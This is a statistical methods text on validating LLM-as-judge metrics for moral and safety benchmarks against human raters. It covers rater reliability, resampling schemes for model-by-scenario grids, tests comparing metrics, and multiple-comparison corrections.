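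A metric can track the true scores better than a single rater without any special insight into ethics, because lapses and personal quirks limit the rater's correlation with those scores to $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63. The good metric's squared correlation with the true scores is 0.64, which is the reliability of about 2.7 raters, so it could replace two raters but would fall slightly short of a panel of three.

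The comparison must therefore evaluate the metric and the human raters against the same target. Comparing human–human agreement on single ratings with metric–human agreement on average ratings favours the metric, because averages are less noisy.

### More responses or more raters

A study could collect 300 ratings to measure response-level agreement on one list of independently drawn responses. The table shows the typical results the good metric would have under each way of dividing those ratings among responses. The intervals combine Bonett and Wright's formula with the correction for attenuation, assuming the reliability is known.

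| Responses | Raters per response | Measured tau | 95% interval for the true tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.45 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.80 |

For a fixed total number of ratings, using one rater per response gives the narrowest interval because it covers the most responses, although it also gives the lowest measured tau. Using three raters per response loses very little precision and lets researchers estimate rater reliability, which they can't do with one. Three raters are therefore a sensible default here. Another option is to collect one rating for most responses and several for a random subset.

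At the model level, the number of models is usually fixed, so extra ratings can only make each model's average more precise. Suppose *K* raters each read every model's responses to *M* scenarios. The error variance that affects the ranking is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{MK}$$

The first term reflects models being unusually good or bad at particular scenarios, the second reflects raters favoring particular models, and the third covers everything else. The budget fixes the product *MK* and hence the third term, so the choice of design depends on the first two. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends estimating these variances in a pilot, then computing the reliability of each affordable design.

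For example, suppose the true differences between models have a variance of 1, and the three variances in the formula are 4, 0.1 and 10. With 300 ratings per model, the reliability of the averages is 0.87 with 300 scenarios and one rater per response, 0.90 with 100 scenarios and three raters, 0.89 with 60 scenarios and five raters, and 0.85 with 30 scenarios and ten raters. The best number of raters is $\sqrt{MK\,\sigma^2_{mr}/\sigma^2_{ms}}$, which is 2.7 here.

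If each of the 300 scenarios has its own rater, who scores every model's response to it, the raters' preferences for particular models also average out. Reliability then rises to 0.96 with one rating per response.

### Simulations that favour a hundred raters

Some research recommends far more raters than this. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulates tests that compare two models against human ratings. Model A draws its scores from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B draws from a slightly distorted one. A is better by construction, and the simulation shows how many items and ratings a test needs to detect this. The paper fits the distributions to real data, including 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five people.

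For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting more ratings on each of fewer items often made the test more sensitive, and sensitivity kept improving up to about 100 ratings per item. When the measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the human average, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. Few test sets have the 25,000 ratings this requires. An earlier workshop paper, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, also found that comparing two similar models takes more raters than researchers usually recruit.

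But the advice depends on the measure. Homan and colleagues also counted wins, meaning the share of items on which A came closer to the human average than B, and more items with fewer raters worked better for that measure. Absolute error is different because noise can hide a small model error almost completely. If the human average is off by ten points at random, an extra two-point error will move a model's score closer to that average nearly as often as further away. The extra error shows in full only when there are enough raters to reduce the noise. Tau depends only on order, so it probably behaves more like the count of wins.

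These simulations also treat every rating as independent, as though each person rated a single item. Real raters score many items and carry their habits from one to the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters. They used DICES, a set of 350 conversations that the same 123 people labelled for safety, and the toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. They resampled the real ratings, either ignoring who gave each rating or keeping each person's ratings together. They made model B by copying model A and changing 30% of the responses at random.

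The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a significant difference, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

| Data and measure | Ignoring who rated | Keeping raters together |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, accuracy of the most common label | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
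| Toxicity, accuracy of the most common label | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |

Keeping each rater's ratings together raised the P values even when the total number of ratings stayed the same. For accuracy on DICES, the P value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When the researchers changed only 20% of the responses, that test needed 25,000 ratings to reach significance if they ignored rater identity. If they accounted for it, even 50,000 ratings were not enough. Ignoring who gave each rating will therefore overstate a validation study's power.

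With 1,000 ratings in total, using 100 raters per response leaves only ten conversations, which may be too few to test a real metric. Ten were enough in the simulation because the random changes affected all conversations alike. A real metric might fail only on certain dilemmas, such as those about medical consent, and ten conversations could easily include none of them.

### Experts, crowds and repeatable rankings

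Machine translation research shows a risk of using cheap raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators with access to whole documents marked errors in the output of the best systems from 2020, for two language pairs. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics also outperformed the crowd workers. Adding more crowd workers would not have corrected the ranking if they tended to miss the same errors.

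*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings used older, weaker systems. Crowd workers can spot a garbled sentence but have more trouble spotting a subtle mistake in fluent output. Current models' moral reasoning is nearly always fluent, so evidence that crowd workers could judge earlier chatbots may not apply to it.

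It is less clear who the experts are in ethics. A doctor can tell whether a response about scarce medicine gets the facts and rules right. Whether the response properly weighs a child's life against an honest report is a moral question, and philosophers' answers may differ from those of the people the decision affects. Builders should choose raters from the group whose judgement the benchmark claims to represent, and then check that those raters understand the task.

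They can also check whether the human ranking would hold if the study were repeated. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) proposes a strict measure of this. Across pairs of studies that used the same method, it counts how often every significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. If a study finds ten significant differences, and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping its direction, all ten will do so only about 60% of the time.

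Most builders cannot afford a second study, but they can drop some raters at random and recompute the human ranking of the models. *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses tau-b to measure how stable the ranking is under such subsampling, which is 1 when the ranking never changes. If the ranking depends on which raters took part, a metric's failure to match it is weak evidence against the metric.

### Moral disagreement as information

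So far, disagreement has counted as error, which makes sense when a rater misreads a response or gets tired. But two careful raters may disagree about a dilemma because they hold different values. Asking raters to rescore a few responses helps separate the two cases. A rater who contradicts their own earlier score has probably made a slip, while one who repeats it is expressing a stable view.

Adding raters does not resolve a disagreement of the second kind. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. A majority vote of five people will choose A 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 people will choose it 98% of the time. The larger vote is very reliable, but a metric that always matches it still contradicts 40% of people. The majority label is also the same as it would be if everyone preferred A.

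*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how such averages can make a metric look better than it is. In MNLI, one of the paper's datasets, five people labelled each item by whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over all items, the language model Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to match the human majority about as well as people matched each other. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

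| Items | Share of items | Between people | Model with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model appeared to match the human raters because of the disputed items, where people agreed so little that almost any judge would have compared well with them. On the unanimous items, it gave a different answer from the raters 11% of the time. This comparison is slightly biased against the model, since selecting unanimous items guarantees a human score of 1.00, and a sixth rater would also have disagreed sometimes. Reporting the two groups separately is still useful, because a safety judge's overall agreement can hide the problem of it contradicting a unanimous panel.

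For matters of perception or attitude, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing the full distribution of the metric's scores with that of human scores. When raters are split on a response, a judge that gives it a middling score every time would then do worse than one whose repeated scores split as the raters' do.

The rating form can also discard information before any averaging takes place. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish forced choice, where raters must pick one answer, from response sets, where they mark every answer they find reasonable. They describe the votes on a response as the result of three steps:

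$$O=F\,(E\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of raters who, after careful reflection, consider each set of answers reasonable. The matrix *E* adds careless errors, *F* describes how raters pick one answer from their set, and *O* is the resulting distribution of votes.

Suppose that 20 of 100 raters consider a response harmful, 20 consider it harmless, and 60 think either label is reasonable. If three quarters of the undecided raters pick "harmless" when they have to choose, the vote is 65 to 35 for "harmless". A judge that answers "harmful" would then look wrong, even though 80 of the 100 raters would have accepted that answer. A filter meant to block whatever most people could reasonably call harmful would let this response through if it relied on the vote.

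Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. An easy remedy is to give raters a "maybe" option and tell them to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) present a statistical procedure for testing whether a language model represents a group of raters as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

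1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how closely the model's label and the omitted rater's label each match the labels of the remaining raters.
2. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Items on which they do equally well count towards both shares.
3. Subtract a margin ε from the rater's share, and test whether the model's share is significantly higher than what remains. The usual test is a paired t-test, or a rank-based test if there are fewer than 30 items.
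4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the P values for the number of tests.
5. Compute the winning rate, which is the share of raters whom the model significantly beats. The model passes if this is at least one half.

Suppose three people and a judge label 50 responses as safe or unsafe. The judge matches the other two raters better than the first rater does on 12 responses, worse on 8 and equally well on 30. The judge therefore does at least as well as the first rater on 42 of the 50 responses (0.84), and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 38 (0.76). With a margin of 0.15, the P value is about 0.007, so the judge beats this rater. It also needs to beat at least one of the other two.

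The judge passes in this example because of the margin, without which the P value would be 0.19. Calderon and colleagues justify the margin by the money and effort that a model saves, and suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat, but not much, worse than a typical rater. If the counts of 12 and 8 were swapped, the judge would fail with 50 responses but pass with a few hundred in the same proportions. The margin is also most generous where raters are most expert, which is hard to accept for a safety benchmark if mistakes could do serious harm. Calderon and colleagues do allow a different value if researchers can defend it.

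In trials with six language models on ten datasets, the best model usually passed with fewer than 100 items at a margin of 0.2 and needed 100 to 150 at a margin of 0.1. On three of the datasets, even the best model failed regardless of the number of items.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the test in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, a study of what individual neurons in language models do. Three graduate students labelled 50 instances of each of two tasks, and the margin was 0.15. The first task was to pick the description that best explained a neuron's activity. The judge's average share was 0.89, against 0.81 for the students, and the judge beat two of the three. The second task was to compare two descriptions. The shares were 0.897 and 0.885, and the judge beat all three students. The second gap is less than one instance in 50, so this result also depends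 heavily on the margin.

The test has two further limits for moral questions. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their procedure always gives the majority label or, for numerical scores, the mean. This judge would match or beat every rater without ever expressing a minority view. The test also weights all items equally, which favours the most common label. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. The language model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores and passed the test on consistency, although its overall correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

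### High agreement and missed problems

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026), Tang and Qu measured what overall agreement can miss. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of which the benchmark labels acceptable. Around 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. On 19 pairs, at most half of them chose the sentence labeled acceptable. These were the problem cases that a validator should find.

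Three language models chose the better sentence in every pair. The researchers compared the models with panels drawn from the human judges, scoring both against the remaining judges.

| Validator | Agreement with majority | Share of problem pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Panel of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Language models | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |

The models scored higher than the five-person panel on agreement but found only two to four of the 19 problem pairs, while a single person found about nine. A validator that approved every label would have reached roughly 94% agreement and found none of the problem pairs. However, only 16% of the pairs that the single person flagged were real problem cases.

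The evidence is limited because there were only 19 problem pairs. The preregistered test compared the best validator with a three-person panel on a score that combines problems found with false alarms. The validator scored lower, but the interval for the difference included zero. The gap was much smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where the models found 38% to 46% of the problem pairs and one person found 50%. The models also no longer beat the five-person panel on agreement.

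When Tang and Qu asked a language model to rate each sentence separately, it flagged many pairs whose labels people supported. Ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those pairs than on the supported pairs the first model accepted. Deleting everything it flagged raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting pairs at random did. The first model and the other ten seem to make mistakes on the same pairs, so using one to filter a benchmark for the others makes the benchmark easier.

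Dangerous responses are often rare. If 5% of a model's responses are dangerous, a random sample of 300 contains about 15, too few to reliably estimate what share of them a judge would catch. Benchmark builders can add responses that people or other tools suspect are dangerous, have several raters read each one, and report the share of dangerous responses the judge catches separately from its overall agreement with raters. Because these additions change how common dangerous responses are in the sample, only the original random sample can show how the judge performs on ordinary responses.

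## Bootstrap intervals and permutation tests for ranked data

The planning formulas treat ranked items as independent draws, but responses in a grid of models and scenarios are not. Resampling methods instead recompute tau on many altered copies of the data. The copies have to vary as data from repeated studies would, so the main decision is what to resample.

### The design effect

The variance formula for tau accounts for the overlap between pairs, but not for responses that share a scenario. A judge that misinterprets a dilemma about medical consent will probably misjudge several answers to it, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first.

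The design effect is the factor by which such dependence reduces the effective sample size. For clusters of *m* responses each,

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}$$

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clusters.

Suppose people and an automatic judge each label five responses to each of 60 scenarios as safe or unsafe, and we measure how often their labels match. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) of these matches within a scenario is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 300 responses give about as much information as 136 independent ones. If the ICC were 1, the judge would match the human labels on either all five responses to a scenario or none of them, and the 300 responses would give only as much information as 60 independent ones.

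The formula is meant for averages, but it is also a rough guide for tau. Showing that a true tau of 0.6 exceeds 0.5 takes 135 independent responses, or about 300 responses if the design effect is 2.2.

Models form clusters too. If 20 models each answer 100 scenarios and a judge slightly favours some models' style, an ICC of only 0.05 within models gives a design effect of 5.95, because each cluster has 100 responses. The 2,000 responses carry about as much information as 336 independent ones. In a full grid, every response belongs to both a scenario and a model, so a single design effect cannot describe both kinds of dependence.

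### Resampling a grid

The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out how to do this for a grid:

1. Draw as many models as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
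2. Draw the scenarios in the same way.
3. Build a new grid from the responses of the drawn models to the drawn scenarios, keeping each response's human and metric scores together.
4. Compute tau on the new grid.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting taus are the limits of a 95% interval.

Leaving out step 1 or step 2 keeps the models or the scenarios fixed, which changes what the interval means.

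| Resampled | Population the interval describes |
|---|---|
| Scenarios only | These same models, on other scenarios of the same kind |
| Models only | Other models of the same kind, on these same scenarios |
| Both | Other models on other scenarios |

A leaderboard that will score future models on new scenarios needs the last of these. Even then, "of the same kind" is a strong assumption, because resampling this year's models cannot show how the metric will perform on next year's.

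Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) named the method of resampling both models and scenarios. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how it works on single cells (one model's response to one scenario). If a model is drawn twice and a scenario three times, the resampled grid contains that model's response to that scenario six times. Any given response has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once.

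Resampling the rows and columns of a model-by-scenario grid independently makes intervals slightly too wide. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for such a grid, and reports that this method mildly overstates the variance. For an average score, the bootstrap counts the noise in single responses three times, once through the model averages, once through the scenario averages and once directly. Suppose the variances due to models, scenarios and single responses are 1, 1 and 10. With 20 models and 100 scenarios, the correct variance of the average is 0.065 and the bootstrap gives 0.075, which makes the interval about 7% too wide. The error is small because differences between the 20 models contribute most of the variance.

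### How the intervals held up on new data

Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested the three schemes on metrics for automatic summaries, where articles take the place of scenarios. Their three datasets had human ratings of 16 to 58 summarisation models on 48 or 100 articles. They randomly split the models and articles in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method, using Pearson's coefficient and QAEval, a metric that checks whether a summary answers questions about the content.

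These are the shares of model-level intervals that contained the new result. Fisher's method is the artanh formula that Bonett and Wright adapted for tau.

| Method | 58 models, 48 articles | 16 models, 100 articles | 25 models, 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample articles only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample models only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

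At the response level, resampling both gave 88% to 93% coverage, and resampling only one gave 62% to 73%. Fisher's formula gave 100% because it treated an average of many correlations as a single correlation, which made its intervals too wide to be useful.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth took 95% as the target, which is too high for this test. An interval that covers the true value 95% of the time would contain the estimate from a second sample of equal size only about 83% of the time, because the second estimate has its own error. Against a target of 83%, resampling both models and articles gives intervals that are about right on the first dataset and too wide on the other two. Resampling models alone comes closer to this target than to 95%. Resampling articles alone gives intervals that are clearly too narrow on all three datasets. A validation study that resamples only its scenarios will therefore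 overstate how well its result carries over to new models.

The intervals were wide even with these datasets, which were among the largest available. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. The model-level tau of one version, ROUGE-2, had an interval from 0.49 to 0.74 on the dataset with 58 models. On the dataset with 16 models, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might misorder as few as 8% of model pairs or slightly more than half. That interval is 0.93 wide, while Bonett and Wright's formula gives a width of at most 0.71 for 16 items. Their formula leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of articles.

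On the dataset with 25 models, the intervals were narrower and the correlations were generally higher. Its creators had chosen summaries with a wide spread of metric scores, which probably made the summaries easier to rank.

### Few items and near-perfect agreement

A bootstrap sample from six models contains only four different models on average, so the resampled taus depend heavily on which models are drawn. The original six may also not include the kind of model that the metric scores incorrectly.

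*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a program that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations, and measures how badly small samples affect the bootstrap. Its simulations cover many shapes of score distribution, with 2,000 samples for each setting. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for an average score contained the true average.

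| Scores | Bootstrap, 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Recommended method, 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 95.6% |
| Continuous, 0 to 1 | 86.2% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Five-point scale | 92.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.6% | 96.1% |

The results are worst for yes-or-no scores because the bootstrap cannot produce a mismatch the sample does not contain. If a judge's labels match human labels 98% of the time, a sample of 15 contains no mismatch 74% of the time. Every resample then shows perfect agreement, and the interval is the single point 100%. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for such data, runs from 80% to 100% for 15 matches out of 15.

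Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The simulations behind this advice cover averages and differences between averages, so it applies directly to the share of matching labels but less so to tau. Kiriliouk and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for tau contained the true value 95.7% of the time with 40 items and unrelated scores. The bootstrap seems adequate for tau when agreement is moderate and there are several dozen items.

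The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when tau is near its upper limit. If a metric puts five responses in the human order, no resample can contain a discordant pair, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, even though a perfect order of five does not rule out a true tau of 0.5.

### Duplicated items and artificial ties

Drawing with replacement also creates ties that were not in the data. When a response appears twice in a resample, its two copies have the same human score and the same metric score. In a list of *n* items, two draws pick the same item with probability 1/*n*. If such self-pairs count as ties in tau-a, the bootstrap taus average

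$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\hat\tau$$

For the five responses about the scarce medicine, the sample tau is 0.6, but the bootstrap taus average 0.48. With 20 responses and the same sample tau, the average would be 0.57.

The direction of the bias depends on the statistic. Accuracy with ties counts each self-pair as a correctly predicted tie, so an accuracy of 0.80 on five responses becomes 0.84 on average. Tau-b and gamma largely avoid the bias because they exclude pairs that are tied on both sides. Response-level agreement is especially prone to this bias when a study resamples models, because each scenario may have only a few responses.

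The simplest remedy is to skip every pair made of two copies of the same item and divide by the number of remaining pairs. If a study needs to resample only scenarios, it can keep all the responses in each drawn scenario, compute tau within each scenario, and average the results. This avoids pairing a response with its own copy, and a scenario drawn twice counts twice in the average.

Another option is the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and never duplicates any. If $\hat\tau_{(i)}$ is the tau without item *i*, and $\bar\tau$ is the average of these values, the standard error is

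$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\tau_{(i)}-\bar\tau\right)^2}$$

For the five responses, leaving out C lowers tau to 0.33, and leaving out any other response raises it to 0.67. The jackknife standard error is 0.27, which gives a 95% interval for tau from −0.12 to 0.91 when computed on the artanh scale and transformed back. The exact calculation under the Mallows model gave −0.30 to 0.95, so the jackknife interval is still somewhat too narrow with so few items. The jackknife also fails when tau is 1, because leaving out an item doesn't change tau.

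For a grid of models and scenarios, the builders can estimate one variance by leaving out one model at a time and another by leaving out one scenario at a time, then add the two. For an average score, this sum counts the noise in single responses twice, while resampling both models and scenarios counts it three times, so the sum is slightly less cautious.

Kiriliouk and colleagues avoid ties by adding randomness to the ranks. Each time they draw an item whose human rank is *r* out of *n*, they replace that rank with a random number from the beta distribution with parameters *r* and *n* + 1 − *r*, whose mean is *r*/(*n* + 1). They do the same for the metric rank. Two copies of an item then get different values, so the new ranks have no ties. With 40 items and unrelated scores, this smoothed bootstrap's intervals covered the true tau 96.4% of the time and were 4% narrower than the ordinary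 bootstrap's.

Smoothing does not solve the problem of near-perfect agreement. *Resampling techniques for a class of smooth, possibly data-adaptive empirical copulas* (2023) tested two forms of smoothing on samples of 20 to 160 items. Both worked well when the true tau was 0 or 0.5. When it was 0.75, the form equivalent to the beta method had coverage well below 95%.

Smoothing also removes genuine ties, which matter when people rate on a five-point scale. *Copula Modeling for Data with Ties* (2016) tested a bootstrap that reproduces the ties in the original data, and found its intervals valid for samples of more than 100 or taus above 0.5. For a study with coarse ratings and fewer items, the jackknife or the tie-aware intervals of Pohle and colleagues are probably better.

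### When to resample raters

All these schemes keep the raters fixed, so the interval describes agreement with the people who took part. Builders who want to claim agreement with other people from the same group need to resample the raters too, and how they do this depends on which raters rated which items.

If each response has its own randomly chosen raters, resampling responses already accounts for differences between raters. If a large panel rated everything, the builders can draw raters with replacement, as well as models and scenarios, and recompute the average human scores each time. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, by Owen and Eckles, develops a method for data with more than two such crossed factors. If raters each scored a batch of responses, resampling should keep all of a rater's scores together.

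A panel of three raters is too small to resample. A draw of three with replacement includes all three raters only 22% of the time, and just one rater 11% of the time. Reporting the metric's agreement with each rater separately, and with the panel after leaving out each rater in turn, is more informative than an interval built from such draws.

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had three people and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 209 customer-service audio recordings from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clear speech and natural rhythm. The researchers resampled the recordings 1,000 times, keeping each recording's ratings together, and compared the average rank correlation between the model and each person with the average between pairs of people.

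The intervals for the correlation between people and for the judge's correlation with people overlapped on seven of the eight qualities. The exception was audio clarity, where the interval was 0.34 to 0.58 between people and 0.00 to 0.30 between the judge and people.

Resampling whole recordings was sensible, but the intervals leave out two sources of uncertainty. The researchers kept the three raters fixed, although one rater's average for audio clarity was 3.66 and another's was 4.78. Also, 57 of the recordings were damaged versions of ten originals, each damaged in up to six ways. Versions of the same conversation are not independent, so resampling each original together with its damaged versions would have been safer.

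Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that two correlations are equal. Both correlations came from the same recordings, so Sayyad and colleagues could have computed the difference between them in each resample and reported an interval for that difference. They call the overlap only supporting evidence, partly because the intervals are wide.

### Williams' test for two metrics

The same issue arises when builders choose between two metrics. Both metrics score the same responses and are compared with the same human ratings, so much of the error in their taus is shared and cancels in the difference. One metric can therefore be significantly better than another even when their separate intervals overlap.

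Translation researchers long used Williams' test for this purpose. It works with Pearson correlations. Let $r_X$ and $r_Y$ be the correlations of metrics X and Y with human scores, $r_{XY}$ the correlation between the metrics, and *N* the number of models. The test statistic is

$$t=(r_X-r_Y)\sqrt{\frac{(N-1)(1+r_{XY})}{2K\frac{N-1}{N-3}+\frac{(r_X+r_Y)^2}{4}(1-r_{XY})^3}}$$

$$K=1-r_X^2-r_Y^2-r_{XY}^2+2r_Xr_Yr_{XY}$$

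and the P value comes from Student's t distribution with *N* − 3 degrees of freedom. The more closely the two metrics agree with each other, the smaller the difference that the test can detect.

The result also depends on how high the correlations are. With 16 models and two metrics that correlate at 0.9 with each other, correlations with human scores of 0.95 and 0.85 give a *t* of 2.56 and a one-sided P value of about 0.01. Correlations of 0.65 and 0.55 have the same gap but give a *t* of 1.07 and a P value of about 0.15. Correlations near 1 vary little from sample to sample, so chance rarely produces a gap of 0.1 there, but it often does when correlations are around 0.6.

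Deutsch, Dror and Roth applied Williams' test to German–English translation data from 2019, where the metrics' model-level correlations averaged 0.9. The test found significant differences in 81 of the 231 pairs of metrics. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three remained significant. A judge of moral responses may well have correlations closer to 0.6 than to 0.9.

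The test also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which was mostly untrue of the summary data. Mrkvička and Radimský (2026) point out in *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* that it cannot be used with Kendall's tau, so comparing two taus requires resampling.

### The paired bootstrap and score swapping

The paired bootstrap draws a new grid as before, but keeps each response's human score and both metric scores together. In every resample, it subtracts the other metric's tau from X's. X is better if the whole interval for this difference lies above zero.

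A permutation test estimates how large a difference chance would produce if the metrics were interchangeable. It works like the test in soft pairwise accuracy, but a coin toss for each response decides whether metrics X and Y swap scores, and each round recomputes the difference between their taus. Mrkvička and Radimský count the observed data as one of the rounds, so the P value cannot be zero. With 999 random rounds, its smallest possible value is 0.001.

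A permutation test can swap two metrics' scores only if the scores are comparable. Deutsch, Dror and Roth subtract each metric's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This equalises the average and the spread, but the scores of a judge that uses only five values will still be distributed differently from those of a finely graded metric. Mrkvička and Radimský swap ranks instead. If metric X ranks a response third from the bottom and metric Y ranks it tenth from the bottom, the swap gives the response X's tenth-lowest score and Y's third-lowest, so each metric still uses only its own scores.

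To compare the tests, Deutsch, Dror and Roth needed one metric that was certainly worse than another. They made it by letting ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, see only a random part of each summary's words. They then counted how often each test recognised the full version as better, in 1,000 trials with 16 models and 100 articles:

| Test | Model level | Response level |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping single scores | Highest power | Highest power |
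| Paired bootstrap, resampling both | Close to zero | Lower than swapping |
| Williams' test | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The full metric's correlation with human scores was about 0.6 at the model level and 0.3 at the response level, and Williams' test does poorly with correlations of this size. The bootstrap failed at the model level because its intervals there are too wide. Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend a permutation test that swaps individual scores between metrics.

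Their experiment measured how often the tests found a real difference but not how often they reported a false one, and this omission matters at the model level. Suppose X and Y are equally good for models in general, but X happens to suit these 16 slightly better. When coin tosses mix their scores, each mixed metric takes about half of its scores for every model from X and half from Y. The two mixed metrics therefore have nearly the same model averages and their taus hardly differ, so X's small real advantage on these 16 models looks significant. The test may correctly detect a difference on these models that does not hold for others.

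Swapping all of a model's scores together, with one coin toss per model, better fits claims about new models. This test needs more models, because four allow only 16 combinations of swaps and the P value cannot fall below 0.06. With six models, it can reach 0.016. Swapping all scores for a scenario together fits claims about new scenarios with the same models.

Mrkvička and Radimský object to the paired bootstrap for different reasons: it measures variation around the observed difference instead of around zero, and the items it duplicates create ties. In their simulations, a permutation test that swaps ranks between the two metrics kept the false alarm rate at its nominal level, while the bootstrap's rate was sometimes too low and sometimes too high. But their test assumes that the two metrics are fully interchangeable, not just that their taus are equal, and a coarse judge and a fine-grained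 metric may have the same tau without being interchangeable.

The score-swapping test gave mixed results on published metrics. On two of the three datasets, QAEval and BERTScore had significantly higher model-level correlations than several other metrics, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On the third, which has 25 models, the versions of ROUGE did well.

### Testing many metrics or judge prompts

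People who build metrics using a language model as a judge often try many prompts. If 20 prompts are all no better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of looking better, the chance of at least one false success is 64% when the tests are independent. The chance is lower when the prompts make similar errors, but still above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests needs a P value of 0.0025 or less. The Šidák correction uses a threshold of $1-0.95^{1/20}$, or 0.00256, which is exact for independent tests. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's and protects equally well against false positives. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first P value above its threshold.

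Eight judge models with five prompts each make 40 metrics, and comparing every pair takes 780 tests. A Bonferroni correction then requires a P value below about 0.00006 for each test. Comparing the other 39 metrics with one baseline chosen in advance raises that threshold to about 0.0013, so builders should decide which comparisons they need before running any.

These corrections are stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly related, as they are when they compare slightly different prompts on the same responses. Resampling can account for this. In each permutation round, the program records the largest difference among all the comparisons, and an observed difference counts as significant only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. The Romano–Wolf procedure refines this method by removing the clearest differences first and recalculating the threshold for the rest.

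Arawjo tested such corrections on average scores and recommends Romano–Wolf only for at least 30 items, because it is unstable below that. For smaller samples, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which refines Holm's by using the logical links between pairwise comparisons. For example, if A differs from B, C cannot equal both. For confidence intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. In the simulations, its average coverage for a whole set of intervals never fell below 95% for any type of score or sample size.

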